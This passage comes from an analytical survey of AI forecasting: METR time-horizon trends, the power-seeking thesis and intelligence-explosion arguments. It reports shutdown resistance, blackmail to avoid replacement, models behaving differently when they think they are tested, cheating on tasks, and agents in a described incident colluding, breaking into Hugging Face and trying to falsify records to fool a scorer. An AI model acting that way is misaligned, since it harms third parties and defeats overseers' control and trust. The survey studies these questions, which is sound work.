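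The correction changes the doubling time less than it changes the horizons. In the January figures, the horizon rises from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, or about 6.5 doublings. Cutting the Opus 4.5 figure by 20% removes a third of a doubling, which makes the doubling time about 5% longer.

### When the line reaches a month of work

Claude Opus 4.6 appeared in early February 2026 with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. The horizon would have to double 3.8 times to reach a working month, which is about 167 hours. It would get there in January 2027 with a doubling time of 89 days, in June 2027 with 131 days, and in February 2028 with 196 days. The 12-hour estimate takes account of the March correction, but the doubling times predate it.

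The starting point is also uncertain, since METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The table shows when the horizon would reach 167 hours if it started at either end of that interval or at the central estimate.

| Doubling time | Starting from 5 hours | Starting from 12 hours | Starting from 66 hours |
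|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | May 2027 | January 2027 | June 2026 |
| 131 days | November 2027 | June 2027 | July 2026 |
| 196 days | October 2028 | February 2028 | October 2026 |

The dates span more than two years, even though every calculation assumes the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, makes similar projections from trend lines starting in 2019 and 2023. To get a range of dates, it repeats the fit 10,000 times on random selections of the models. The range therefore reflects the choice of models but not the choice of tasks, which had changed METR's doubling time by a fifth. The paper presents its dates as conditional on the fitted trend continuing.

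*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September, about 210 days after Opus 4.6. If the horizon was 12 hours when Opus 4.6 came out, a doubling time of 89 days predicts 62 hours by Astra's release, 131 days predicts 37 hours and 196 days predicts 25 hours. On this rough check, the 131-day prediction is closest to a 40-hour week.

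This is only one second-hand, rounded figure, and METR had changed the tasks again. It is still evidence against the 196-day line, which uses the longest record, and it suggests that the true figure for Opus 4.6 was well below 66 hours.

### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

METR can place a model's horizon accurately only if the model fails some of the tasks. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, so few tasks were left that could show the limit of its abilities. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated how long the rest would take. Lee quotes David Rein, a researcher at METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

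In its progress report for February, METR (2026) described the enlarged task set as nearly saturated. When it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. One of the original paper's authors, replying to criticism in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, said that the team had made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars.

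The human times are uncertain as well. METR averages only the successful attempts and treats the result as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

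The doubling time is so stable because multiplying every human time by the same number moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. This does shift the dates. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at 131 days each. The slope would change if the error grew or shrank with task length. For example, ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR used stronger people for the harder tasks, though the public data isn't enough to test this. Those people would have finished faster than typical professionals, so the horizons of recent models would be too low and the true doubling time would be shorter than estimated.

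METR's method also assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) drops this assumption and estimates the relation from data on 228 tasks and 26 models. It finds that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, and rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

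The leading models crossed this easy stretch in 2023 and 2024, so it probably accounts for some of the faster growth in the shorter windows. It can't account for all of it, because the horizon doubled about every 97 days after that, from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 a year later.

Cheating, where a model satisfies the scoring program without doing the task, can matter more than any of these problems. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, and human reviewers then decide how to score them. In June 2026, METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 11 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the cheating. At 131 days per doubling, the lowest and highest estimates are about 20 months of progress apart.

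### Reliability and real work

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar, because the main problem with these systems is that they are unreliable. He also points out that the chart covers only software tasks and can't show that a model does most of what people can do in 16 hours.

METR accepts the second point. On the first, it replies that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken tasks could ruin the result. The curve for Opus 4.5, for example, puts its 99% horizon at about seven seconds. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, because the 50% and 80% horizons have done so. The 80% horizon has grown unevenly between models. Opus 4.5's was 27 minutes, no longer than older models had reached, but Mythos Preview's was about four hours a few months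 later.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the tasks are too artificial for us to learn much from the chart. He lists differences from real work that METR itself had named: a program scores every task, the agent doesn't have to deal with other agents, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. He also considers the sample of people small and biased.

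METR agrees that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work. In its follow-up studies, agents did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it. METR also found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons differed greatly. It therefore largely concedes that the horizon lengths it measures don't apply to real work, but defends the rate of growth.

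Data from inside AI companies can test that defence. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed its researchers' real tasks. The first two rows of the table below are OpenAI's figures. The last two are rough estimates made by fitting METR's curve to those figures, assuming typical task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
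| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks, but the 80% horizon barely changed. The 80% figures are less reliable because they extend the curve from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes. However, the writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also gets 16 minutes for OpenAI after adjusting its data for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. His figure for Google is about nine minutes.

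Naam compares these figures with 80% horizons that forecasters estimate from a model's score on a general index of ability. Those estimates are 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. If the gap stayed at 33 times, real work would lag behind the chart by five doublings, which is less than two years at the recent pace. Naam argues that the gap is growing, and the OpenAI data at 80% success support him.

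The two sides therefore disagree partly because they look at different success rates. Agents have become much better at long tasks while still failing about a fifth of quite short ones. The 50% horizon is more useful when someone can easily check the result and try again. For work that nobody checks, even an 80% success rate is a lenient standard, and METR's headline trend is little help in predicting when AI systems will be able to do it.

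AI's success also depends on the kind of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. METR's November update added open-ended tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design a new test of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the same kind of task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

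### Looking for a mechanism

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues at METR found that agents had more trouble stringing many actions together than carrying out each one. They attributed the growth in the length of tasks agents can complete mainly to greater reliability, better recovery from mistakes, better reasoning and better use of tools. This identifies which skills improved but doesn't explain why they would improve at a steady rate.

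The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a more precise account in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose that an agent has a constant chance of a fatal mistake for each minute that the task would take a person. Its chance of success then decays like a radioactive atom's chance of survival:

p(t) = 2^(−t/h).

The horizon h is the agent's half-life, so halving the agent's rate of mistakes doubles h. A seven-month doubling time would mean that developers halve the rate of mistakes every seven months.

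This account can be tested because it implies that the 80% horizon is log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5, that would be 93 minutes, more than three times the 27 minutes METR measured.

METR also found that, on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, the model would succeed in all six attempts on only one task in 64. Some tasks are evidently much harder for the model than others of the same length, so random slips can't fully explain its failures. Even if they did, a forecaster would still need to know why the rate of mistakes keeps halving.

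*METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post, estimates that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have grown about tenfold a year since. It links the faster growth to increased use of computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. A developer that uses 1% of its computing power for this can increase the amount up to a hundredfold without buying more computers, but one that already uses half can only double it. The post therefore expected the slower growth to return in 2026 or 2027.

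This is the most useful of the proposed mechanisms because it predicts what would end the fast growth and roughly when. It also fits the gap between performance on tests and on real work, since reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer. The slowdown had not appeared in the reported results by November 2026. Faisal gives the current doubling time as 3.6 months, which is still tenfold growth a year. But a line fitted over several years can hide a slowdown in the last few months.

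### Exponential or faster than exponential

METR compared several curves in 2025 and found that an exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. It rejected a logistic curve because growth showed no sign of slowing, so the data gave no way to estimate a ceiling.

Some forecasters nevertheless expect the doubling time to keep shrinking. One reason is that an agent that can notice and fix its own mistakes need not fail more often on longer tasks, so the length of task it can complete could grow without limit. Another is that AI systems may speed up AI research. The table starts from a task length of 12 hours in February 2026 and compares a constant doubling time of 131 days with one that shrinks by 10% at each doubling.

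| Horizon | Constant doubling time | Shrinking doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Month of work (167 hours) | June 2027 | April 2027 |
| Year of work (2,000 hours) | September 2028 | January 2028 |
| Ten years of work (20,000 hours) | December 2029 | July 2028 |
| Tasks of any length | Never | September 2029 |

The curves give almost the same date for when AI can complete a month-long task, so forecasters could know that date fairly well without knowing which curve is right.

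The doubling time shrinks from 196 to 131 to 89 days as the window becomes more recent. Either continuing acceleration or a single change of pace around 2024, when reasoning models arrived, would produce this pattern. The doubling time should keep falling if growth is still accelerating, but level off if the pace changed only once.

So far the trend seems to have settled. The horizon doubled about every 97 days in the year before Opus 4.6, and about every 121 days between Opus 4.6 and Astra. But both figures depend heavily on the estimate for Opus 4.6. If its true horizon was 8 hours, well inside METR's interval, the doubling times become 115 and 90 days, and progress appears to be speeding up.

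Several more doublings on one fixed set of tasks would be better evidence, provided the set had enough long tasks that the best models still failed many of them. If the doubling time kept falling while spending on computing power grew at its usual rate, that would favour the faster curve. If it lengthened as reinforcement learning took up more of developers' computing power, that would suggest the fast growth since 2024 was temporary.

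## The prediction that AI agents will seek power

The time horizon measures the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete, but not what a more capable agent would do with its abilities. The best-known forecast about that holds that agents with almost any goal will try to stay in operation, gather resources and gain power, because doing so would help them achieve it. This forecast does not extend a trend, and its scope is close to that of a universal law because it covers systems that nobody has designed yet.

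### Shared means to different ends

*The Basic AI Drives*, by the American computer scientist Omohundro (2008), argued that an AI system with a harmless goal could still do harm. His example was a chess-playing robot, which can't win if someone switches it off and can look further ahead with more computers. Without special precautions, he thought, it would resist attempts to turn it off and would try to break into other machines. He expected sufficiently advanced systems of any design to have such "drives", including drives to improve themselves and to protect their goals from modification, "unless explicitly counteracted". That condition makes his claim a ceteris paribus law.

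In 2012 Nick Bostrom generalised the argument as the instrumental convergence thesis. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. According to the thesis, some instrumental goals make success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom listed self-preservation, keeping one's goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

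Bostrom combined this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an intelligent agent could have any final goal. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow retells Bostrom's example of a system that wants only to calculate the digits of π. The system could build more computers with more matter, and people might interfere, so it has a reason to take the resources people depend on and to get rid of the people. Bostrom concluded that the default outcome of creating a superintelligence is existential catastrophe, such as human extinction.

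The thesis moves from what would be useful to what agents will do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Gallow, also a philosopher, says that being a billionaire might help him too, but he would rather have the time it would take to become one. Thorstad separates claims of increasing strength:

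- Power would be useful to agents with many different goals.
- Agents with many different goals will pursue power.
- They will pursue so much of it that, if they succeed, humanity will permanently lose control of its future.

The conclusion of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument, for example, is that by 2070 some systems with goals their developers did not intend will seek power over people, and that this power-seeking will grow until humanity has no power left. Thorstad thinks that such arguments depend on the claim that people would permanently lose control, while their supporters mostly defend the claim that power would be useful to AI agents.

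### Four end states

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a formal version of part of the argument. In the paper's model, an agent moves among a finite number of states, and a reward function gives each state a reward.

Suppose the agent can finish in any of four states and then stays there for good. One is shutdown, and the others are rooms A, B and C. The agent cares only about its average reward in the long run, so only the reward of the final state matters. If the four rewards come independently from the same continuous distribution, each state has a one-in-four chance of carrying the highest. The agent therefore prefers to avoid shutdown in three cases out of four. With n rooms instead of three, the chance that it avoids shutdown is

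n / (n + 1),

which is 99% for 99 rooms.

The theorem does not depend on a particular distribution. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways, and only six of these give shutdown the highest reward. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that, however the rewards start out, at least as many rearrangements of them favour finishing somewhere other than shutdown as favour shutdown.

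"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the power of a state as, roughly, the best long-run reward that the agent can reach from it, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the best of n rewards averages n/(n + 1). Shutdown leaves the agent with one possible reward and so has a power of 1/2, while a state from which it can still choose among three rooms has a power of 3/4. Avoiding shutdown therefore counts as seeking power. The same reasoning applies to the video game Pac-Man, where dying leads to a single "game over" state and staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. Most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most have nothing to do with the game's real score.

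The result about shutdown rests on several assumptions:

- The agent follows an optimal policy, meaning that it always makes the choices that earn the most reward.
- It always knows which state it is in.
- It cares about the long-run average, so rewards along the way don't matter.
- Shutdown is a single state that it can never leave, and it can reach other lasting states instead.
- Every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally.

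Turner and colleagues acknowledged that even superhuman systems are rarely optimal in complicated tasks. They also acknowledged that some rearrangements are more likely than others, because designers usually try to choose good rewards. They conjectured, but did not prove, that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others.

### If an agent's desires were random

Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that nobody can predict the desires of a superintelligent agent, which he calls Sia, and asks what Sia would do if her desires were random. For any two acts with different expected consequences, random desires are as likely to favour one as the other. If Sia has to choose between tending a garden and seizing the world's computers, she is no more likely to prefer seizing the computers than tending the garden.

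When Sia has more options, Gallow does find some biases. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts with predictable results, but Gallow sees no reason to think that gaining resources or technology has more predictable results than other acts.

An agent with random desires is more likely to keep them than to change them. Suppose she will later choose between *a* and *b*, and that changing her desires would make her choose *a*. If she keeps her desires, she gets whichever of the two she now prefers. If she changes them, she gets a third outcome, *a* with altered desires. Each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be the one she likes best, so she keeps her desires two times out of three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Both claims can be true, since most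 random desires may favour keeping those desires even if rationality does not require it.

Finally, Sia tends to choose acts that leave her more choices later. If someone offers her a different prize on each of twelve days and she can take only one, the first is her favourite only one time in twelve, so she usually waits. The arithmetic is the same as in the four-state example.

But keeping choices open can mean risking death. Gallow imagines that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. Sia is more likely to play, because playing can lead to more choices. Getting rid of people might also leave her with fewer choices, since other agents tend to force decisions on her.

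Gallow's results offer only limited reassurance. He shows that if Sia has four options and her desires are random, the probability that she chooses any given option is at least one in eight, which is an enormous risk if one option is to exterminate humanity. But this minimum shrinks quickly as the number of options grows, and Gallow argues only that catastrophe is not the default outcome. He thinks that learning more requires studying what desires real systems are likely to have.

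### Do trained systems resemble random ones?

Thorstad shows that the theorem's conclusion depends on how the modeller counts states. He replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like count sheep and can never leave. If nine Dreamland states replaced shutdown in the four-state example, nine of the twelve end states would be harmless, and the agent would go to Dreamland in three cases out of four. If real agents behaved like that, developers could remove the danger by giving them a Dreamland. But if real agents would recognise that the nine states are much the same, counting states is not a good way to predict what they would do. Henry Adams's law of phases had a similar defect, because its dates depended on the unit of time.

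A defender can reply that nine ways of counting sheep would carry almost the same reward, so they are effectively one option, while the futures open to a working agent differ. This is reasonable, but it requires an assumption about what the agent cares about, which the argument was supposed to avoid.

Thorstad also objects that developers do not choose a system's goals at random. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would describe a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Giving him the options of blackmail and murder adds many more rearrangements that favour crime, without making him any more likely to be a criminal. He expects a superintelligent system to learn enough about morality, even from imperfect training, to see that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity.

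In support, Thorstad points out that language models already understand a good deal about morality. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Researchers have found systems that learned the wrong goal, such as one that collected keys when it should have been opening chests, but he notes that many of these systems were very simple.

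Supporters of the theorem have tried to extend it to more realistic agents. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed that the agent need not be optimal, as long as changing its target reliably changes what it pursues. In "Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents" (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assumed that training leaves an agent with one of the many goals that fit the rewards it received. Those rewards don't determine how the agent values new situations, so a version of the counting argument applies there. Thorstad's objection still applies, because nothing shows that trained systems extend their goals to new situations at random. Turner wrote in 2023 that he sometimes fantasised about retracting the original paper, because it might mislead people about what reinforcement learning produces in practice.

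Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the thesis that AI agents will seek power, but thinks it may predict little, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by power without knowing its goals. For example, a library gives a lot of power to an agent that wants to prove theorems and very little to one that wants to mine copper. He thinks the thesis predicts more about agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. This makes sense, since an agent that controlled everything could both use the library and mine copper.

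Even an agent that seeks power may not want it enough to destroy humanity for it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to states, which may seek power without destroying all their competitors because they care at least a little about the people who live in those competing states.

### A law of agents or a typical situation

Koertge's four-line schema can express the thesis either as a law or as a model of a typical situation.

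| Line | Law of agents | Typical situation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A is a capable agent with some final goal. | A can't reach its goal by the permitted means, more access is within reach, and A cares little about the reasons not to take it. |
| 2 | For any such agent, the appropriate act is to gain power. | In such a situation, the appropriate act is to take the access. |
| 3 | Agents act appropriately. | Agents act appropriately. |
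| 4 | So A will seek power. | So A will take the access. |

If the thesis is a law, a forecaster who doesn't know an advanced agent's goals or circumstances can still predict that it will seek power. Line 1 is easy to establish, but Gallow and Thorstad give good reasons to doubt line 2. Adding "unless counteracted" makes line 2 more plausible. Like any such proviso, it also makes the claim harder to test, unless a defender says beforehand which kinds of training would counteract the drive to seek power.

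If the thesis describes a typical situation, line 2 is much more plausible, but the forecaster has to show that the situation will arise. The model then predicts that trouble is likely when, for example, an agent has a nearly impossible task, can easily get more access and has learned to care more about passing than about staying within limits. It also suggests remedies, since changing any of these conditions should make power-seeking less likely. But nobody can use it to predict that a future system will try to take over the world just because it is intelligent.

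The two readings also predict different experimental results. If the situation matters most, the same model should behave very differently when researchers change only the task or the instructions.

### Experiments on shutdown and replacement

In "Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models" (2025), researchers at the nonprofit Palisade Research gave AI models a series of simple maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. Several models sometimes interfered with the shutdown to complete the task, even when instructed not to. In some versions of the test, this happened in up to 97% of runs.

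Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated an early version of the experiment. When they made it clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, the models stopped resisting. They concluded that conflicting instructions had confused the models, which were not trying to survive. Palisade's later tests still found some resistance under clearer instructions, so confusion may not explain every case. But changing the wording had a large effect, so the situation seems to explain the models' behavior better than a universal law does.

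Anthropic's "Agentic Misalignment" (2025) tested 16 models as email assistants at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The scenario was designed to leave the models few other ways to prevent the replacement. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of the runs where it said it was being evaluated. These results show that some models will do serious harm to avoid replacement, but not how often they would face such a choice in ordinary use.

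### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had designed the situation to test whether the agents would seek power. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened from the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their actions and reasoning.

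OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually the ones with these tasks. They soon worked out how to produce the required answers, but they believed that a scoring program would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had not set up such a check. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

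This supports the weaker claims in the thesis. To pass a test, the agents sought information, wider access, shared tools and ways to falsify records of their actions. Omohundro's chess robot would break into other machines for much the same reason.

However, the incident is weak evidence that agents with *different* final goals converge on the same means. The agents all had the same kind of goal and ran on only a few models from one company, so for this purpose the 700 that joined the attack are closer to one observation than to 700 independent ones.

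The agents also didn't consistently try to preserve themselves. Some ran experiments that risked ruining their own chances to get information for the group, and several crashed or ended their own runs as a result. Agents often recruited others for these experiments because those others had little budget left or believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. Self-preservation may have mattered only when it helped with the task. This fits Bostrom's view that survival is a means to other ends, but it also suggests that an agent's situation can make survival unimportant.

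Omohundro's prediction about measurement was less accurate. He expected almost all systems to protect whatever measures their success from corruption, but these agents spent days trying to corrupt it. A defender could answer that the scorer belonged to OpenAI and was not part of the agents. But the distinction matters in practice, because an agent pursuing a high score has an incentive to tamper with the scoring.

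METR's findings do not show that the agents wanted power for its own sake or control over people, though agents can do serious damage without wanting world domination. In the cases METR examined, the agents that reasoned about falsifying their records wanted to fool the automated scorer, not humans. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply once many runs had ended and the attack had revealed little about the scorer. The situational reading explains this well, since breaking into more of Hugging Face's systems would no longer help the agents pass the test.

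METR's investigation could not determine how far such agents would go. The team spent six days at OpenAI, could not run the main model involved, and relied heavily on AI systems, which it described as often unreliable, to read the records. METR's agreement with OpenAI also kept it from examining whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and how their training had produced the behaviour. Those questions matter most for the claim that AI agents will permanently disempower humanity.

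One finding counts against Thorstad's optimism about moral understanding. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Even so, of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% joined in. They reasoned that the research would be useful, and they tended to help their "peers". GPT-4o's refusal to give people tumours is therefore weak evidence of what an agent would do during a task it can't pass honestly.

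## Forecasts that AI will speed up AI research

Every trend in AI capabilities has so far depended on human researchers. If AI systems take over much of their work, how fast AI improves will depend partly on how good it already is, and past rates may be a poor guide. Anyone who expects progress to accelerate for this reason has to argue from the mechanism that would cause it, because they can't predict a change in the trend by extending it.

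### Good's intelligence explosion

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on German codes during the Second World War, gave the classic argument. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper often dated to 1965, began by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The argument itself is short:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
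2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vernor Vinge quoted the passage in his 1993 essay *Technological Singularity*, but thought Good had not followed the idea to its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would not be humanity's tool.

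In Popper's terms, the four steps make a conditional prediction. Good also wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century. That date was wrong, but this doesn't refute the conditional prediction, because nobody built the machine.

The weak point is step 4. Suppose each machine designs a successor that is 10% better, but each design takes twice as long as the last. The machines keep improving, but more and more slowly. Good needed a further premise about how quickly the design problems get harder, and most of the later debate is about that premise.

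### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about the intelligence explosion in a long series of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Both thought machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century and that its effects would be enormous. They disagreed mainly about how likely a single AI was to go suddenly, and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

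Hanson reasoned from economic history in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008). He divided the human past into periods of roughly steady growth, separated by abrupt jumps. He measured growth by population for hunter-gatherers and early farmers, and by output for more recent times.

| Economy | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous economy |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | About 250,000 years | – |
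| Farming | About 900 years | About 250 times |
| Industry | About 15 years | About 60 times |
| The next one, if the pattern holds | Three weeks to three months | 60 to 250 times |

The article gives "a week to a month" for the last row, which is shorter than its other figures imply. Hanson argued that machines able to do most mental work could cause the next jump, because human labour is the scarcest input in the economy and such machines would be much quicker to make than new workers are to raise and educate. He expected the acceleration to spread across the whole economy, as farming and industry had, rather than start in one laboratory's computer.

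The pattern has only two well-documented jumps, and Hanson treated it cautiously. When Yudkowsky asked him, Hanson put the probability that the series would not continue at between a quarter and a half.

Hanson's most telling case is a team led by the engineer Douglas Engelbart in the 1960s, which built computer tools to help it build better computer tools. In 1968 it demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. If tools that improve tools could make a small group unstoppable, Engelbart's team had an excellent chance. Instead it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, and that a few brilliant ideas aren't enough.

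Yudkowsky was flabbergasted by the comparison with Engelbart. He argued that Engelbart's tools helped people think but left their brains the same, whereas an AI could rewrite the algorithms it thinks with. He illustrated the difference with a bond that pays $10 a year. If the owner spends the interest, the total she receives grows linearly, but if she uses it to buy more bonds, the total grows exponentially. He thought human history resembled the first case at the level that mattered most, because the brain's design had hardly changed while people used it to invent everything else.

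He therefore denied that farming and industry belonged in the same reference class as a self-improving AI. In *The Weak Inside View*, he explained that he distrusts a trend once its cause has changed. Human engineers, thinking at human speed, produced Moore's law, so he argued against assuming the same doubling time if minds running a million times faster replaced them. He was willing to predict that progress would speed up, but not by how much.

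Hanson replied that it is far too easy to invent new theories. He said theories should be tested on nearby cases, where evidence is plentiful, before anyone applies them to a distant future. Economists had tested their ideas about growth for decades, while few people besides Yudkowsky had used his. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have predicted the arrival of human intelligence using only ideas tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that an observer at that time might not have had enough evidence to predict it.

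Yudkowsky's longer 2013 report links his objection with the Lucas critique. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a pattern in past economic data may break down when a government changes its policy, because people change their behaviour in response. This is a reasonable ground for distrusting the growth modes, but it shows only that the old pattern may fail. Yudkowsky needed separate evidence for what would replace it.

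He thought that self-improvement would almost certainly either stall or take off within weeks or hours. He compared it to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron releases 0.9994 new ones on average and grows if it releases 1.0006. Any outcome in between would require conditions to fall within a range he called "extremely narrow". One of his examples of stalling was a program that speeds up other programs. It can speed itself up once, by perhaps 50%, but running it on itself again brings no further improvement.

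Neither man predicted how AI would actually develop. Hanson guessed that engineers would first succeed by copying human brains into computers. Yudkowsky thought researchers were unlikely to push an AI fairly smoothly towards human ability while it lacked the insight to improve itself, and he wrote that if they did, it would count against him to some degree. Progress since then looks much more like that smooth path, and several competing companies have shared in it, which fits Hanson's picture better. But Yudkowsky's central claim is about systems that can do AI research as well as people, so smooth progress before that point is only weak evidence against it.

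### A simple growth model

Economists can turn much of this dispute into a question about two numbers. Let A be software efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model of a given ability. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, became about 700 times cheaper in computing terms by 2026. Let R be research input, meaning all the work and equipment that goes into improving the software. In a standard model of innovation, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, A grows at the rate

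g = c × R^λ × A^(−β).

Here c is a constant. A 1% increase in research input raises the growth rate by about λ%, and λ is below 1 if extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The other exponent, β, measures how much harder improvements become as the easy ones run out.

If people do all the research, R has to keep growing to hold the growth rate g steady. If AI does all the research instead, and better software lets the same computers do proportionately more of it, then R rises in proportion to A. In that case g is proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises over time only if λ is greater than β.

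Each time A doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β). Each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last if λ − β is 0.2, and 1.15 times as long if it is −0.2. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| | λ − β = 0.2 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 12 months | 13.8 months |
| Third doubling | 9.1 months | 12 months | 15.8 months |
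| Sixth doubling | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Total time for 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| Total time for 20 doublings (about a million-fold) | 7.2 years | 20 years | 101 years |

In the first column, the doubling times shrink so fast that A becomes infinite after 7.7 years. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the exponents must change at some point.

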